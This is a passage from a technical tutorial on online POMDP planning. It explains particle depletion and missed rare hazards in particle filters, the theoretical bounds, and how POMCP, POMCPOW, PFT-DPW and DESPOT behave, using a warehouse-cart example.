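After several observations, a few particles often hold almost all the weight. Resampling then fills the set with copies of them, and the other possible states are lost. This is called particle depletion, and it gets worse with more state dimensions and longer observation sequences. It happens partly because the bootstrap filter moves its particles before it takes the observation into account, so many of them end up in states that the observation makes very unlikely. *Value-Directed Sampling Methods for Monitoring POMDPs* (Poupart, Ortiz and Boutilier, 2013) first reweights the old particles by the probability that each would lead to the real observation, then samples next states given that observation. This requires an explicit model that a program can rearrange.

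A standard measure of depletion is the effective sample size, 1 / Σw², where the weights add up to 1. It equals N when all the weights are equal and 1 when one particle has all the weight. For the cart's 1,000 particles, it is about 865 after "clear" and 518 after "blocked". Some filters, including the one in *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs*, resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold.

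Holding off on resampling makes a large difference when hazards are rare. Suppose the cart draws 20 particles before it looks. The chance that none of them represents the blocked state is 0.8²⁰, or 1.2%. If the sensor then reads "clear" and the filter immediately resamples 20 particles, that chance rises to about 45%. The resampled set contains no sign that the blocked state has been lost.

Random changes in the state can repair some of the damage by spreading out particles that have bunched together. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (Tan and Xu, 2026) proves that a filter's error stays bounded over time, and shrinks with more particles, under two conditions. First, at every step there must be some minimum chance that the next state is drawn from a fixed distribution, regardless of the current state. Second, every observation must have a likelihood above some positive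 floor in every state. On a version of the Tiger problem that satisfies both, the error due to the filter fell from 0.144 with 8 particles to 0.012 with 512. The cart problem meets the second condition because the sensor can always be wrong, but it fails the first because the corridor never changes. Once the filter has lost every particle in which the corridor is blocked, no later step brings them back.

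### A hazard that no particle contains

If a hazard has probability p under the belief, K independent particles all miss it with probability

(1 − p)^K

Tan and Xu give a case of the same formula for an agent searching for an item that is equally likely to be in any of several places. The table shows the chance of missing a hazard entirely. The first row is for the cart's pallet after a "clear" reading.

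| Probability of the hazard | 20 particles | 100 particles | 1,000 particles | 3,000 particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2% | 42% | 1.3% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% | under 0.001% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 37% | 5% |

It takes about 3,000 independent particles to have a 95% chance that at least one represents a hazard with probability 0.1%. Resampled particles are partly copies of each other, so a filter that resamples usually needs more. If no particle represents the hazard, a planner that limits failure probability estimates its risk as zero. A shield that relies on the belief support lets the cart through, because the support no longer includes a state in which the corridor is blocked.

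Even when the particle set includes the hazard, the estimated risk can fall on the wrong side of the safety limit. After a "clear" reading, the cart's true risk is 4.2%. With 100 particles, the estimate exceeds a 5% limit about one time in four. With 8,000 particles, the estimate still falls within a 4% limit about one time in six. The number of particles a safety check needs depends mostly on how close the true risk is to the limit.

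### Putting lost states back

Silver and Veness repaired their filter by adding altered copies of existing particles, a step called reinvigoration. On their larger test problems, a planner that ran n simulations added n/16 new particles after each real step. In Battleship, where the agent fires at hidden ships, the program swapped two ships of different sizes, put two smaller ships in the place of a larger one, or moved up to four ships, and kept the result if the layout was legal. In a partially observable version of Pac-Man, it moved one or two ghosts to random places and kept the result if it was consistent with the last observation.

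These alterations restore lost possibilities, but not in the right proportions. Suppose the cart has 1,000 particles after a "clear" reading, 42 of them blocked, and adds 62 copies with the corridor's state switched. About 60 of the copies are blocked, so the estimated risk rises from 4.2% to 9.6%. If the filter simulates a new reading for each copy and keeps only the copies whose reading is "clear", the estimate is 5.1%, which would still stop the cart under a 5% limit. Overestimating risk reduces reward. Where hazards are common, the same method adds too many safe states and the estimate is too low.

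Other systems add particles only when the current set fits the observations badly. *Tru-POMDP* (2025), a task planner for partly hidden scenes, discards particles that are inconsistent with the observation and uses a language model to generate new hypotheses when the remaining weight drops below a threshold such as 0.3. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) also adds particles when the total weight is low, and uses sets of only 10 particles.

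This kind of alarm does not detect a missing hazard. If the cart has lost all its blocked particles and the sensor reads "clear", every remaining particle has a weight of 0.85, so the total weight is higher than it would be for the correct belief. The effective sample size is also at its maximum because all the weights are equal. The filter therefore passes both checks even though it no longer represents the possibility of a blockage.

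A more direct fix is to deliberately sample the dangerous states. In *Risk Sensitive Particle Filters*, Thrun, Langford and Verma (2001) include a model of costs when they generate particles, so the filter is more likely to track states where a tracking failure would incur a high cost. They compute those costs from the value function of the fully observable problem and test the filter on two mobile robot tasks.

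The cart can do something similar with importance weights. It draws "blocked" half the time instead of a fifth, and gives each blocked particle a starting weight of 0.4 and each clear one 1.6. After a "clear" reading, the weighted share of blocked particles is still 4.2% on average, but the chance that 20 particles contain none is now about one in a million. DESPOT applies a version of this idea to scenarios during the search. The designer has to know in advance which states are dangerous, so the method doesn't help with hazards that nobody listed.

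### Sampling less of the state

A Rao-Blackwellised filter samples only the variables whose distribution has no convenient formula, and attaches to each particle an exact distribution over the rest. In *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs*, a search-and-rescue robot maps a building while it looks for victims. Each particle holds the robot's position, a Gaussian for each landmark, and the probability that a victim is at each landmark.

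With 10 particles that each carried a probability distribution, the position errors were smaller than with 10,000 ordinary particles, and about 50 were enough for nearly the best achievable accuracy. Each of these particles takes longer to update, but reaching a given accuracy takes much less computation overall. Planning also improved when the planner averaged over the attached distributions instead of drawing one value from them. It needed 100 search iterations to match the reward that an ordinary planner got from 1,500.

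This removes the missing-hazard problem for any variable whose probability can be calculated with a formula. If the cart's position were also uncertain, each particle could hold one position and the exact probability of a blocked corridor. That probability would be 4.2% after "clear" even with a single particle. The method doesn't suit grid maps, where one laser reading depends on all the cells along the beam together and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of cells.

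### Learning to generate the belief

Corso and colleagues replaced the filter with a neural network that takes the whole history of actions and observations and generates states consistent with it. They trained two kinds of generator on 90,000 simulated ore maps, then compared them with particle filters in the mining problem, where an agent drills for information and then decides whether to mine or abandon the site.

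The better generator was a diffusion model, which produces a map by removing noise step by step. Its closest sample to the true map was 2.02 away on the paper's distance measure, against 2.52 for a filter with 100,000 particles. The filter stopped improving after about 10 observations because of depletion, while the diffusion model kept improving. On 46 test maps, the diffusion model gave an average return of 7.04, against 6.10 for the best particle filter with the same planner. It took about 15 times as long as the 100,000-particle filter to produce its samples. The other kind of generator, a generative adversarial network, was much faster, but its returns were only 1.78 to 2.45.

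The test problem suits this approach because the ore never moves, so the agent is uncertain only about a fixed map. The final choice between mining and abandoning improved only slightly, from 70% correct to 72%. The evaluation did not test whether the generator gives rare states their correct probability. Unlimited samples prevent depletion, but a hazard with a 0.1% probability still needs about 3,000 samples to appear reliably, and the comparison used 500.

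*Particle Filtering with Generative Trajectory Models for State Estimation and Control* (2026) uses one pretrained model to generate states, observations and actions together. Each particle combines a guess about the world with a plan, and the method uses the particle weights to choose among the plans without tree search.

### Planning over sets of particles

An ordinary filter works between real steps. During the search, the planner also needs beliefs for imagined futures, and it can use the weighted filter there too. Lim, Becker and colleagues (2022), in *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs*, make this precise by defining a particle-belief MDP. An MDP is a decision problem in which the agent sees the state, and here the "state" is the whole set of C weighted particles. One simulated step works as follows:

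1. Pick one particle with probability proportional to its weight, and simulate an observation from it.
2. Move all C particles forward with the chosen action.
3. Multiply each particle's weight by the likelihood of the simulated observation.
4. Return the new set, with the weighted average of the particles' rewards.

Any sampling-based MDP planner can run on this model. Each simulated step takes O(C) times as much computation as in the original problem, because the planner has to move C particles instead of one. Storing beliefs also takes O(C) times as much memory.

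Lim and colleagues prove that the optimal action values of the two problems are close. They assume that:

- the set of actions is finite;
- rewards are bounded, with the largest size R_max, and γ is less than 1;
- the problem ends within D steps;
- the planner can sample from the simulator and evaluate the observation likelihood;
- the planner considers only beliefs that the agent can reach from the starting belief;
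- a constant d limits how much more likely any sequence of observations can be under one particular sequence of states than it is on average.

For the cart, d is 0.85 / 0.29, or about 2.9. A very precise sensor makes d very large, and a noise-free continuous sensor makes it infinite, in which case the theorem no longer applies.

Choose an accuracy η and a failure probability δ, and write V_max for R_max / (1 − γ). If C is the larger of

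(4 V_max d / η)²

and

(64 V_max² / η²) · [ D ln(24 |A|^((D+1)/D) V_max² D / η²) + ln(1/δ) ]

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the action values at the root satisfy

|Q(b, a) − Q_C(b̄, a)| ≤ 2η / (1 − γ)

where Q is the optimal value in the original POMDP and Q_C is the optimal value in the particle-belief MDP, starting from the sampled set b̄. The sizes of the state and observation spaces do not appear, although a larger problem may have a larger d.

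The formula is impractical for choosing C. For three actions, two steps, rewards up to 10 and γ = 0.95, it requires about 200 billion particles to get within 1 of the true value with 95% probability. Real planners need far fewer. Lim and colleagues held the number of searches fixed and found that reward stopped improving before the particle count reached 10 on two of their five test problems, and kept rising gradually on the others.

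A designer who tunes C on reward could easily stop at 10 particles, which miss a 1% hazard 90% of the time.

### What a bound on value leaves open

Even a perfect estimate of the cart's reward gives no information about collisions. Adding a collision penalty to the reward accounts for them but also raises V_max. If the penalty increases the largest reward in magnitude from 10 to 100, C must be more than 100 times larger to keep the same accuracy.

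Even then, the bound limits an average. Poupart and colleagues bound the value lost through one approximate belief update by

γ^(t+1) · (2ε(1 − δ) + δh)

where t is the step at which the approximation happens, ε is the accuracy of the value estimates, δ is the chance that they are worse than that, and h is the most the agent can lose by acting badly. The last term allows a disaster, provided it is rare enough. An expected loss of 0.1, for example, could be a loss of 100 on one run in a thousand.

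A planner can instead bound the failure probability directly, by averaging a cost that is 1 for failure and 0 otherwise. Poupart and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which says that with

N = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

independent samples of such a cost, the average is too low by more than ε with probability at most δ. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, N is about 15,000. An estimate of zero for a hazard of 0.5% would still satisfy that bound. To pin down a risk to within 0.1 percentage points takes 1.5 million samples, 500 times as many as a 0.1% hazard needs just to appear.

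The designer can allow for the error by tightening the limit. With 15,000 samples and a limit of 0.05, the cart would have to treat any estimate above 0.04 as unsafe, so it would usually turn back after a "clear" reading even though the true risk is 0.042. With 60,000 samples the margin shrinks to 0.005, and the cart would usually go through.

All of this holds only if the belief at the root is correct. Silver and Veness prove that POMCP's search converges to the best policy given the true belief, and Lim and colleagues' guarantee for a planner acting over many real steps assumes an exact Bayes update between steps. In their experiments, they used a separate particle filter for that update, with more particles than the search used. Inside the search, a particle in the set generates each observation, so at least one particle always fits it, but a real observation may fit none of them.

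## Searching with POMCP and its versions for continuous spaces

Every POMCP simulation starts from one of the particles at the root. POMCP chooses which possible futures to simulate in its limited time by Monte Carlo tree search, which first succeeded in computer Go. This method grows a tree one node at a time and estimates each node's value by averaging the results of the simulations that passed through it. In POMCP, a node stands for a history h and stores N(h), the number of simulations that have reached it; V(h), their average return (discounted total reward) from that point on; and B(h), the particles that arrived there.

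### One simulation, step by step

Silver and Veness run the following steps over and over until time runs out:

1. Draw a state at random from the root's particles.
2. At each node already in the tree, choose the action with the highest score (explained below). The simulator returns a next state, an observation and a reward, and the simulation moves to the child node for that action and observation.
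3. On reaching a history that is not yet in the tree, add one node for it.
4. From there, follow the default policy, such as random moves, until future rewards are too heavily discounted to matter. This part is the rollout. Silver and Veness stopped it when the discount fell to 0.01, which takes about 90 steps with γ = 0.95.
5. Go back up the path. At each node, add 1 to the count, add the simulated state to the particles, and move the average towards the new return R by V ← V + (R − V) / N.

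The agent then executes the action with the highest average return at the root. When the real observation arrives, the child node that matches it becomes the new root. The planner prunes the rest of the tree, since those histories can no longer happen.

POMCP does not compute a belief at any step. Each simulation needs one simulator call per time step, so POMCP can run hundreds of thousands of simulations per second.

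### Choosing the next action to try

The score in step 2 has to balance two needs. The planner should put most simulations into actions that look good, so that it estimates them accurately, but it should also return to actions that may have looked bad only through bad luck. Statisticians study this trade-off as the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006), treated every node of a search tree as a separate bandit problem and applied a known bandit rule, UCB1, to each. The combination has the name UCT. In POMCP, the score of action a after history h is

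V(ha) + c √( ln N(h) / N(ha) )

where ha is the history h followed by action a. The second term is an exploration bonus. It shrinks as the planner tries the action more and slowly grows while the planner tries others.

Suppose the cart has run 100 simulations, counting only reward, with c = 6:

| Action | Visits | Average return | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GO | 60 | 10 | 1.66 | 11.66 |
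| LOOK | 25 | 7.2 | 2.58 | 9.78 |
| DETOUR | 15 | 4 | 3.32 | 7.32 |

The search tries GO for roughly the next 1,300 simulations, because GO always returns 10 and its score falls only as its bonus shrinks. LOOK's score is then higher, so the search tries LOOK again.

LOOK's average of 7.2 mixes the results of different plans, since about 70% of the simulations that looked then chose GO and the rest chose DETOUR. Counting only reward, choosing GO regardless of the reading is worth 9. The average will rise slowly towards 9 as the search favours GO in the nodes below, but like any average in a search tree, it lags behind the value of the best plan found beneath it.

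The constant c has to match the scale of the rewards. Silver and Veness set it to the highest return in trial runs with no bonus minus the lowest return in trial rollouts. For the cart, that is 10 − 3 = 7.

### What the convergence theorem needs

Silver and Veness prove that, for a finite horizon and a suitable c, V(h) converges to the optimal value for every history that can follow the root, with a bias that shrinks in proportion to ln N(h) / N(h). The proof treats each history as a state in a fully observable problem. If a planner draws the start state from the true belief and simulates forward, each history is as likely as it would be in that problem, so the existing analysis of UCT applies.

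The argument therefore depends on a correct root belief. If that belief is wrong, the search samples histories at the wrong rates and converges to the best policy for a different problem.

The borrowed analysis also had a gap. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, point out that Kocsis and Szepesvári's proof relies on a lemma that requires a kind of independence the search does not have. The actions chosen at a node depend on earlier results below it, so returns from that node drift as the search learns. The proof needs the averages to settle exponentially fast, which is unlikely even for an ordinary bandit problem. Shah and colleagues repair the result by replacing the logarithm with a power of the visit count, so that the bonus is proportional to

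N(h)^(1/4) / √N(ha)

This bonus keeps the search exploring for longer. With the same constant, it is 1.5 times as large as the logarithmic bonus after 100 visits and 8.5 times as large after a million. *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (2025) extends the analysis to random state changes, and *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) uses similar bonuses with a risk-sensitive objective instead of the average return.

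### The 2010 results

POMCP was first tested on problems that earlier planners could solve and on others too large for them. On RockSample, POMCP had one second per action, while the offline solver SARSOP had about 1,000 seconds in advance and an exact model. A "rollouts only" planner ran the same simulations as POMCP without building a tree.

| RockSample problem | Rollouts only | POMCP | SARSOP |
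|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 grid, 8 rocks | 9.46 | 20.71 | 21.39 |
| 11 × 11 grid, 11 rocks | 8.70 | 20.01 | 21.56 |
| 15 × 15 grid, 15 rocks | 7.56 | 15.32 | could not run |

In Battleship, POMCP sank all the ships more than 50 moves sooner than random play. The search tree helped little in this game, because the actions differed only slightly in value while the returns varied a lot. In the partially observable version of Pac-Man, POMCP averaged 260 points without hints about the game, compared with 130 for rollouts alone.

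Hints about which actions to prefer raised POMCP's Pac-Man score to over 300. Silver and Veness listed preferred actions, such as moving in a direction with no visible ghost, used them in the rollouts, and started each one with ten imaginary visits and a high return. The RockSample scores in the table also depend on such hints. When Ye and colleagues reran POMCP with a strict limit of one second per step, it scored lower on all three RockSample problems (16.80, 18.10 and 12.23). They suggest differences in settings and hardware may explain the gap.

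### When the default policy misleads the search

Ye and colleagues also designed a small problem, Bridge Crossing, to expose a weakness in POMCP. A person has to cross a dark bridge with ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, starting near position 0. Every move has a penalty of 1, except the last step off the far end, which has none. At any point the person can call for rescue, which ends the task with a penalty of 20 plus the current position. The person receives no observations on the way, so a policy is a list of actions. There are fewer than 177,147 lists of up to ten actions, so a program can check them all. The best policy is to walk forward ten times, which scores −7.40 with γ = 0.95.

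POMCP scored −20.00. Its default policy was to call for rescue immediately, so whenever a simulation reached a new node, the rollout ended the attempt there. Walking k steps from position 0 and then calling gives a return of −(20 + k · 0.95^k):

| Plan | Return |
|---|---|
| Call at once | −20.00 |
| Walk 1 step, then call | −20.95 |
| Walk 5 steps, then call | −23.87 |
| Walk 9 steps, then call | −25.67 |
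| Walk 10 steps and cross | −7.40 |

Each extra step before the tenth makes the estimate worse, so the search goes back to favoring a call for rescue long before it finds the crossing. Ye and colleagues tried values of c from 1 to 10,000 and kept the best. They report that a larger c helps somewhat but does not solve the problem.

An engineer cannot tell from the root that the answer is wrong. Calling for rescue has many visits and returns exactly −20 every time, so it looks like a thoroughly tested best action. A narrow spread of returns shows that the planner has measured its current plan well, but it gives no information about plans that the search has not reached.

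A safe route has the same structure as the bridge if every step along it carries a penalty and the reward comes only at the end, while a riskier option gives its reward immediately. A poor default policy can also make the planner undervalue a sensor. Suppose the cart receives a penalty of 50 per collision. GO is then worth 0, DETOUR 4 and the LOOK plan 5.76. If the default policy picks GO or DETOUR at random after a reading, LOOK's first estimates average −1 + (0 + 4) / 2 = 1, which is lower than DETOUR's 4. More visits correct this because the cart's tree is only two decisions deep, but the correction may take far longer in a deeper tree.

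### How slow UCT can be

*Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) had already shown how bad this can get, and *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrected an oversight in its proof. The 2007 paper's example is a chain of D decisions. At each one, the planner can either continue or stop and collect a reward, which gets smaller the further it has gone. Continuing to the end earns the highest reward.

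In this chain, continuing always looks slightly worse than stopping, so each level receives only a small share of the visits that reach the level above, and these shares multiply with depth. For D = 16 there are only 65,536 possible action sequences, but Orseau and Munos's inequalities imply that UCT needs more than 10^7,500 simulations before it first reaches the best one.

The exploration bonus fails here because it does not give a true upper limit on an action's value. It would if the returns from a node always came from the same distribution, but they depend on choices further down the tree that the search is still improving. The search can neglect a branch almost indefinitely because it looked bad early, when the choices below it were poor.

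The larger bonus that repairs the convergence proof ensures convergence in the limit but doesn't make it fast, so it has a milder form of the same weakness. For D = 32, Orseau and Munos's bound for a bonus of that shape is 2^1024 simulations, although the tree has only about 4.3 billion sequences. Coquelin and Munos propose a safer bonus that grows exponentially with the remaining depth, but the search then tries all actions almost equally for a very long time, even when one is clearly better.

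These chains are designed to make UCT perform badly. On random game trees with two moves per turn, Kocsis and Szepesvári found that the number of simulations needed grew roughly as 2^(D/2), about the same rate as alpha-beta search, a standard method for such games. A designer can check for the harmful pattern by running the planner with several default policies and seeing whether it picks the same action each time.

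### Continuous observations and progressive widening

POMCP's search, like its particle filter, fails when observations are continuous. With a distance sensor, every simulation of LOOK would add a new child node, and the tree would never grow past its first layer. Continuous actions cause the same problem, since UCB1 always selects an untried action before repeating one.

The standard remedy is progressive widening, which limits a node with N visits to about

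k N^α

children, where k and α are constants that the designer chooses. While there is room, the planner adds a new child. Otherwise it returns to an old one, picking observations in proportion to how often simulations have generated them. Applying the rule to both actions and observations is called double progressive widening. *Voronoi Progressive Widening* (2020) improves the choice of new actions by dividing the action space into cells around the actions already tried, which lets the planner sample near the good ones.

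Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces*, show that adding progressive widening to POMCP is not enough. The tree becomes deeper, but each observation node contains only one particle because only one simulation produced that exact reading, so planning from the node amounts to planning with the state known.

They prove that a slightly modified version of this planner converges to the QMDP value, which is the value an agent would have if it could see the true state from the next step onwards. More computing time therefore brings it closer to this incorrect value.

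To see the problem in the cart example, suppose that a collision has a penalty of 50, the sensor reports a distance, and a fourth action, WAIT, has a penalty of 0.5 and gives no reading. The planner assumes that it will know after one step whether the corridor is blocked. It would then go if the corridor is clear and detour if it is blocked, for an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8. Subtracting each action's penalty gives 7.8 for LOOK and 8.3 for WAIT, so the cart waits. Waiting gives no information, so the cart makes the same choice at every later step.

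Without WAIT, the planner would choose LOOK but predict no collisions afterwards, because in every simulated node a pallet is either certainly present or certainly absent. With a sensor no better than the original, the real collision risk of looking and then going after a "clear" reading is 3%, so a safety check that used these nodes would underestimate the danger.

### Two repairs: POMCPOW and PFT-DPW

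Sunberg and Kochenderfer propose two planners that keep several weighted particles in each node. POMCPOW changes how a simulation passes through an observation node:

1. Simulate one step, which gives a next state and an observation.
2. If the action has room for another child, add the new observation. Otherwise, pick one of the existing observations.
3. Add the next state to that child's particles, weighted by the likelihood of the child's observation in that state.
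4. If the child is new, run a rollout. Otherwise, draw a state from its weighted particles and continue from there.

States from many simulations now share a node, and the weights account for how well each state fits the node's observation. If the observation is a short distance, a state with a clear corridor can still be in the node, but with a small weight. The particle sets grow with visits, so the beliefs are most detailed in the most visited parts of the tree. With n simulations of depth d, the running time is of order n d log n.

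PFT-DPW runs a particle filter to give each node a complete set of m particles, as in Lim and colleagues' particle-belief MDP. Every new node therefore requires m simulator calls. The designer has to choose m in advance, and it is the same throughout the tree. Because the nodes are beliefs, PFT-DPW can also handle rewards that depend on the belief.

Unlike POMCP, both planners need a formula for the observation likelihood. Sunberg and Kochenderfer argue that this is a minor drawback in practice, since the particle filter that tracks the real state usually needs one too.

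They compared the planners with one second of computation per step. The table gives average rewards over 1,000 runs:

| Problem | POMCPOW | PFT-DPW | POMCP with widening only | QMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light Dark | 56.1 | 57.2 | −7.3 | −6.4 |
| Sub Hunt | 69.2 | 77.4 | 28.3 | 28.0 |
| Van der Pol Tag | 29.3 | 27.2 | 16.4 | not run |
| Lane changes | 30.9 | 21.4 | 29.6 | not run |

In Light Dark, an agent must stop exactly at the origin but can locate itself accurately only near position 10, so a good policy goes there first. The planner that uses only widening heads straight for the origin, as the theory predicts, and scores about the same as QMDP. In Sub Hunt, a submarine can find its target with active sonar, but using it alerts the target and cuts the chance of a hit to 60%. Only POMCPOW and PFT-DPW use the sonar well.

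In the lane-changing problem, a car doesn't need to take extra actions to gather information, because it learns how other drivers behave just by driving near them. Widening alone did nearly as well as POMCPOW, and DESPOT, which builds its tree from a fixed set of scenarios, did better than both.

A simpler alternative is to round the observations to a grid and run ordinary POMCP. This scored 61.1 on Light Dark, the best result of all, but no grid size worked on Sub Hunt, where each observation has eight sonar readings.

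PFT-DPW did well with only 20 particles per node, but a set that small often misses rare hazards. A new POMCPOW node starts with one particle and gains one per visit, so deeper nodes have very few.

Widening also limits which observations the planner considers. The tuned values of α were so small that the limit hardly grew. In Light Dark, an action with 10,000 visits had about nine observations below it, so a warning observation that occurs 1% of the time had about a 9% chance of being among them. *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs with Continuous Spaces through Dual Ascent* (Jamgochian, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2022) adds cost budgets to these planners and lists among its method's limitations that widening can miss high-cost parts of the tree.

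### Guarantees after a finite number of simulations

A guarantee that a planner converges as the number of simulations grows without bound is of little help to a robot with one second to plan. *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (Kong and Indelman, 2026) gives the first probabilistic bound on the error of this kind of search after n simulations. *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) analyses a related search for continuous problems in which the agent observes the state directly.

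Kong and Indelman first treat discrete observations. They give POMCP the larger bonus from Shah and colleagues and assume that rewards are bounded and that every observation that can occur has at least some minimum probability, which limits the number of branches. The chance of a large error at the root then falls as a power of the size of the error. For continuous observations, they divide the sensor's range into cells and use the centre of each cell to stand for every reading inside it. This turns the problem into a discrete one, at the price of a rounding error. To bound that error they assume that:

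- similar readings lead to similar beliefs;
- similar beliefs have similar optimal values;
- a limited number of small cells can cover the whole range of readings;
- after any history, readings near every point in the range have some minimum probability.

The result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ₁ − δ₂, the error in the estimated value at the root is at most

(2β/δ₁)^(1/ξ) / n^(1−η) + G · [γ(1 − γ^L) / (1 − γ)] · [ K · (ln(mH/δ₂) / m)^(1/d) ]^κ

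The first term is the search error. The constants β, ξ and η come from the bonus, and with the usual choice η = 1/2, quadrupling the number of simulations halves this term. The second term is the rounding error. L is the planning horizon, m is the number of cells below the action where this error is largest, H is the number of histories in the tree, and d is the dimension of the observation. G, K and κ describe how smooth the problem is, with κ at most 1.

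The rounding error shrinks slowly when each observation contains many sensor readings. Even if κ = 1 and the logarithm is ignored, halving the error takes twice as many cells for a single distance reading and 256 times as many for an eight-beam sonar. If widening lets the number of cells grow with the square root of the visits, the sonar needs 65,536 times as many visits. The constant β also depends on the horizon and on the gap between the best action and the others, so the bound does not rule out the very slow convergence possible in Orseau and Munos's chain.

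The last assumption excludes sensors that cannot produce some readings in some situations. To satisfy it in their experiment, Kong and Indelman replaced 5% of the readings with uniform noise. The theorem also assumes a fixed horizon and, like Lim and colleagues' bound, covers only the estimated value.

Voro-POMCPOW adds a new cell when progressive widening allows it and otherwise assigns each observation to the nearest existing centre. On a small version of Light Dark with three actions, a horizon of three steps and 5,000 simulations per decision, it averaged a return of 6.04 over 100 runs of ten steps, against 6.09 for POMCPOW. The difference is well within the noise.

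The computed bound on the error was 1.99 at 80% confidence and 2.02 at 90%. Rewards in this problem lie between 0 and 1, so the true value over three steps is between 0 and 2.85. Always guessing the midpoint, without running any simulations, would give an error of at most 1.43.

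## Searching with DESPOT and handling hazards within it

POMCP draws new random outcomes in every simulation and uses running averages to tell good actions from bad. DESPOT, short for Determinized Sparse Partially Observable Tree, draws its random outcomes before the search starts and then looks for the policy that does best on them. The planner can then keep upper and lower bounds on the value of each node, which show how far its current plan might be from the best one. However, a policy can look good only because it suits the sampled outcomes.

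### Scenarios and the sparse tree

A scenario is a start state drawn from the belief, followed by a list of random numbers between 0 and 1:

φ = (s₀, φ₁, φ₂, …)

A deterministic simulator takes a state, an action and one of these numbers, and returns a next state and an observation:

(s′, z) = g(s, a, φ)

If φ is drawn uniformly at random, the results follow the POMDP's transition and observation probabilities, T and O. The same action in the same state always has the same result for a given φ. A programmer can usually make an ordinary simulator work this way by passing it the random numbers instead of letting it draw its own.

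For the cart, one scenario might be a blocked corridor with φ₁ = 0.91. If the simulator makes LOOK's reading correct whenever φ₁ is at most 0.85, LOOK always returns a false "clear" in this scenario. The cart collides whether it goes at once or after the reading. Every policy faces the same scenarios, so differences in their scores come from the policies.

DESPOT samples K scenarios and considers every sequence of actions in each. The tree keeps all the action branches but only the observation branches that some scenario produces, so it has on the order of |A|^D K nodes instead of (|A||Z|)^D. With 500 scenarios, Laser Tag at depth 2 shrinks from more than 5 × 10¹³ nodes to about 12,500. The largest RockSample problem at depth 10 shrinks only from 6 × 10¹⁷ to 5 × 10¹⁵, because it has just three observations and most of its branching comes from actions. The planner therefore has to avoid building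 most of the tree.

Each node b holds the set Φ_b of scenarios that reach it, and their current states serve as the node's particles. Scenarios with the same history share a node, and the planner has to choose one action for all of them. An older method, hindsight optimisation, builds a separate tree for each scenario and averages the best results, which amounts to planning with knowledge of the future. With a collision penalty of 50, hindsight optimisation values the cart's position at 8.8, the same inflated figure as QMDP, while the LOOK plan is worth only 5.76.

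### Closing the gap between two bounds

Like POMCP, the search needs a default policy. Simulating this policy in a node's scenarios gives a lower bound on the node's value, since the agent can always fall back on it. A crude upper bound is R_max / (1 − γ), where R_max is the largest reward. Other upper bounds come from hindsight optimisation or from solving the problem as if the state were visible.

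Ye and colleagues then repeat these steps until the gap at the root is small enough or time runs out:

1. Start at the root and follow the action with the highest upper bound.
2. Among the observations below that action, follow the one with the largest excess uncertainty (explained below).
3. On reaching a leaf, add a child for each action and each observation that its scenarios produce, and give each child its starting bounds.
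4. Continue down until the excess uncertainty is no longer positive, the depth limit is reached or the pruning rule applies.
5. Go back up the path, updating both bounds at each node with Bellman's equation.

The excess uncertainty of a child b′ is

E(b′) = ε(b′) − (|Φ_b′| / K) · ξ · ε(b₀)

where ε is the gap between a node's bounds, weighted by its share of the scenarios, and ξ is a constant that Ye and colleagues set to 0.95. The second term is the child's share of the gap that the planner is aiming for at the root. A child with a larger gap than its share is holding up the search.

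Suppose the cart has 500 scenarios in exactly the true proportions, a collision penalty of 50, and DETOUR as its default policy. The upper bounds assume the cart can see the pallet.

| Node | Scenarios | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap | Excess uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 500 | 4 | 8.8 | 4.8 | 0.24 |
| After a "clear" reading | 355 | 2.84 | 6.92 | 4.08 | 0.84 |
| After a "blocked" reading | 145 | 1.16 | 1.88 | 0.72 | −0.60 |

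GO is worth 0 and DETOUR 4, while LOOK could be worth up to −1 + 6.92 + 1.88 = 7.8, so the search follows LOOK and then the "clear" reading. There it finds that GO is worth 5.6, counting the 15 scenarios that collide. The root's lower and upper bounds are now 5.76 and 6.48. If the search stopped here, the planner would choose LOOK. A second pass, through the "blocked" node, brings both bounds to 5.76.

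POMCP has no equivalent of DESPOT's upper bound. In Bridge Crossing, that bound kept DESPOT from ruling out the unexplored crossing, and DESPOT found the best policy using the same default policy that led POMCP to a worse one.

With a depth limit of D, each pass adds at most about D + K nodes, so a thousand passes with K = 500 and D = 90 add at most about 590,000. If the search stops early, its policy is worse than the best policy in the full sampled tree by at most the remaining gap plus any amount by which the starting upper bounds were too low. This guarantee covers only the sampled scenarios.

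### When a policy fits the sample too well

Ye and colleagues built a small problem, Adventurer, to show how searching on a sample can go wrong. A vehicle starts at one end of a row of five cells, with a treasure at the other end. Each move has a 50% chance of wrecking the vehicle, and a wreck ends the task with a penalty of 10. A sensor reports the treasure's value, correctly 70% of the time. Driving all the way for an average treasure is worth about −2.7, so the best policy is to stay put, which is worth 0.

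In one test, 1,000 full trees were built from 500 scenarios each and searched without any safeguard against overfitting. When the treasure had two possible values, the search picked the right action in every tree. With 50 possible values, it wrongly picked moving in about half of them. A move wrecks the vehicle in about half of the 500 scenarios, and the remaining scenarios are divided among 50 readings, which leaves about five for each. In some of these small groups, the vehicle happens to survive the next moves. The search plans to keep moving after those readings and to stop after the others, as if the reading had predicted survival.

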